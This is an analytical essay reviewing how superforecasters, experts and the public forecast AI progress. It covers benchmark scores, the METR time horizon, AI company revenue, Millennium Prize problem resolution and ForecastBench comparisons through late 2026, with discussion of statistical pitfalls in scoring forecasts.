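In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews those outcomes. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that later occurred.

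| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than both groups expected all four times, but this is weaker evidence than four separate errors would be. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If a single advance in language models was bound to produce all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest figure in the column. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since all four results came from the same wave of progress, so the superforecasters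 may have made one bad error rather than four.

The same people expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Facilities that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

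Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned variables that change slowly, or unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who scores a panel on gradual change should therefore also score a trend line for comparison.

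People's accuracy on these questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of risk by 2100. That is discouraging for LEAP's organisers, who hope to use near-term accuracy to help judge members' long-term views.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who already expected rapid progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI scored a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted, about a year ahead, how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. Most had five years or less of experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

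| Quantity | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: everyday jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
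| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Five outcomes landed above the median forecast and two below. If outcomes were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly half the time, so these forecasters had no clear bias in either direction. Epoch AI suggests that they underestimated Cybench scores partly because some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

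The revenue forecast was too low partly because its baseline was outdated. The survey used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, while the three companies' actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The outdated baseline accounts for 40% of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest.

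The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both levels rose. They gave only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. Nobody could score the forecast about persuasion because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

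LEAP's members answered in the summer of 2025, only months before the end of the year, but their FrontierMath forecasts for that date were lower. The median expert expected 31% and the median member of the public 27%. One reason may be that the institute had shown them a baseline of 19%, whereas AI Digest had updated its figure to 24%. The outcome was still just inside the range of 23% to 41%, to which the median expert gave a 50% chance.

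The larger error came in 2026, when Todd reports a score of 94% by September. The median expert had forecast 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave only a 25% chance to a score above 93% even by 2030. The experts were forecasting the highest score reached by each date, so later models can't lower it, although the institute may adjust the result if the problems were in a model's training data.

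Todd checked several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that, for the most part, only AI company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasts about the wider economy held up best. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd sees none.

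Todd chose which forecasts to compare. Many of the errors have a common cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's own forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmarks improve. If a score tends to double, people who saw it rise from 2% to 4% should expect it to rise from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to expect 12% by adding the same two points.

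A panel that has missed one acceleration can correct itself, and Todd's forecasts did improve after the end of 2025. But the correction can also come too late, as it did for the economists who missed the 1990s productivity boom and were still raising their forecasts when the boom ended.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The median forecast for the end of 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of experts answered below 30% and another quarter above 81%.

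Two solutions followed in 2026. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, developed with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) describes independent checks of the proof's 17 million lines of computer-readable code.

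The answer to LEAP's question is yes only if the Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problems, credibly reports by the deadline that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. Five mathematicians in the field decide whether the help was substantial by voting on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without it. Without such a report, the answer is no, even if someone has found a correct proof.

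The prize takes longer because, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, then wait at least two years and win broad acceptance. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the Clay Institute awarded the prize in 2010. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute said in December 2026 that a computer check alone does not meet its rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof.

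LEAP's rule requires only a report that someone has found a solution, which the Clay Institute could issue before it awards any money. If the rule required an award, the answer for 2027 would have to be no, because even a proof published today in a journal could not win before December 2028, but the answer for 2030 could still be yes. The Forecasting Research Institute will have to decide whether a statement like the one in December satisfies the rule, and it does not appear to have done so yet.

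The 10% forecast is therefore hard to interpret. Each expert's answer combines two judgments:

*forecast = chance that AI finds a solution in time × chance that the Clay Institute reports it in time, if AI does*

An expert who put these probabilities at 40% and 25% would answer 10%, and so would one who put them at 10% and 100%. The events of 2026 should have surprised the second expert much more than the first. Members' written reasons can help to tell the two apart, since many members with low forecasts mentioned the two-year wait.

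Other forecasts show that most people really were surprised. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. A two-year wait can't explain a 28-year error. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year.

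### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon can complete about four in five tasks that take an expert three hours, although it may need much less time itself.

In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert expected the best horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The median was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, the result for Anthropic's Mythos model raised the published record to 3.1 hours. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by 84% of what the median expert expected over more than eight months. Late in October, Todd thought the horizon was on track to reach about six hours by year-end, which would be well above all three medians.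 The question can't resolve until the year ends.

The panel's longer-range forecast suggests that experts expected a sharp slowdown. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would pass eight hours around September 2027. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected eight hours only by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The experts' two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 would take more than two years.

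This comparison is rough because the medians may come from different people. If Todd's figure of six hours proves right, the horizon will need less than half a doubling to reach eight hours, and experts will probably have to make their 2030 date years earlier.

### AI against superforecasters

LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for predicting real events. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

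The institute called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Many of those who gave early dates based them partly on the test's design. They wrote that the milestone would mean little, because the benchmark relied heavily on weather, sport and financial data and tested many AI systems every two weeks, so that one would eventually win by chance.

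In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best models. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

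In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment replied that the human baseline came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, although they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Since AI systems now answer different questions, the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on them, and it concedes that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. A more uncertain baseline makes it easier for a system to be "statistically indistinguishable" from it, so that result is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than it sounds.

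Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Dominus (2026), another critic, examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found that, after adjusting for the number of tests, none reliably beat the market price it was shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On those questions, the benchmark can't show that either adds much information beyond the market price.

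Comparing bots with new human forecasts avoids the problem of the old baseline. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by only 0.26 in the summer season, a difference that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

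By late 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with skilled human forecasters on questions like these but had not clearly beaten superforecasters. LEAP's question therefore remains open, though the experts' median forecast of 2030 now looks late. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should make the comparison more reliable.

Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts dispute that this is a special problem. The institute's dashboard of AI-generated risk forecasts could therefore lag behind events even if it is updated every day.

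### Slower measures

LEAP's questions about work, electricity and companionship are closer to the kind of change a long-running panel is meant to record, but forecasts on them take much longer to check.

| Quantity | Median expert's forecast | Figure for comparison | First date in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% (September 2026) | End of 2025 |
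| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours (May 2026) | End of 2026 |
| US work hours that generative AI assists | 18% by the end of 2030 | 5.7% (end of 2025) | End of 2025 |
| US electricity used for AI | 7% in 2030 | 1% (2024) | 2027 |
| US adults who use AI for companionship every day | 15% by the end of 2030 | 6% (July 2025) | Start of 2028 |

None of the three slow questions appears to have an official resolution yet, and only the work-hours question has passed its date. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%.

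Members again forecast too low a level, but they overestimated the growth. They had started from an outdated baseline of 2% instead of 4.1%, so a forecast of 4% meant a doubling, or a rise of two points. The actual rise was 1.6 points, or 39%. Anyone who used only the level to judge whether members had been too cautious would draw the wrong conclusion.

The new figure is little help in judging the forecast for 2030. The share will be about 14% at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by 1.6 percentage points a year, or about 30% if it keeps growing by 39% a year. The median forecast of 18% lies between the two, and it will take several more years of data to show which trend is closer.

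The electricity forecast is harder to check because no official body reports the share that AI uses, and the 1% baseline is the institute's own estimate. The question counts all electricity used by specialised AI servers, whatever they run, but not electricity used by AI software on ordinary servers. The background material included forecasts that all US data centres would use between 4.6% and 9.1% of the country's electricity in 2030. The experts' 7% for AI servers alone is high by that standard, although another estimate in the same material put AI at about 10%. If there are still no official figures on the first date, the institute will ask at least three outside experts to settle the question.

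Only polls from the 12 months before each forecast date count for the companionship question, so nothing published in 2026 can settle the first forecast. If no suitable poll exists, the institute will survey at least 1,000 adults itself. If the true share is 6%, a poll of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A rise from 6% to 15% by the end of 2030 would average about 1.6 points a year. Even if the experts are exactly right, two polls a year apart could easily fail to show a change. The rise would take about two years to stand out clearly from sampling error, longer than FrontierMath scores took to go from 19% to 94%.
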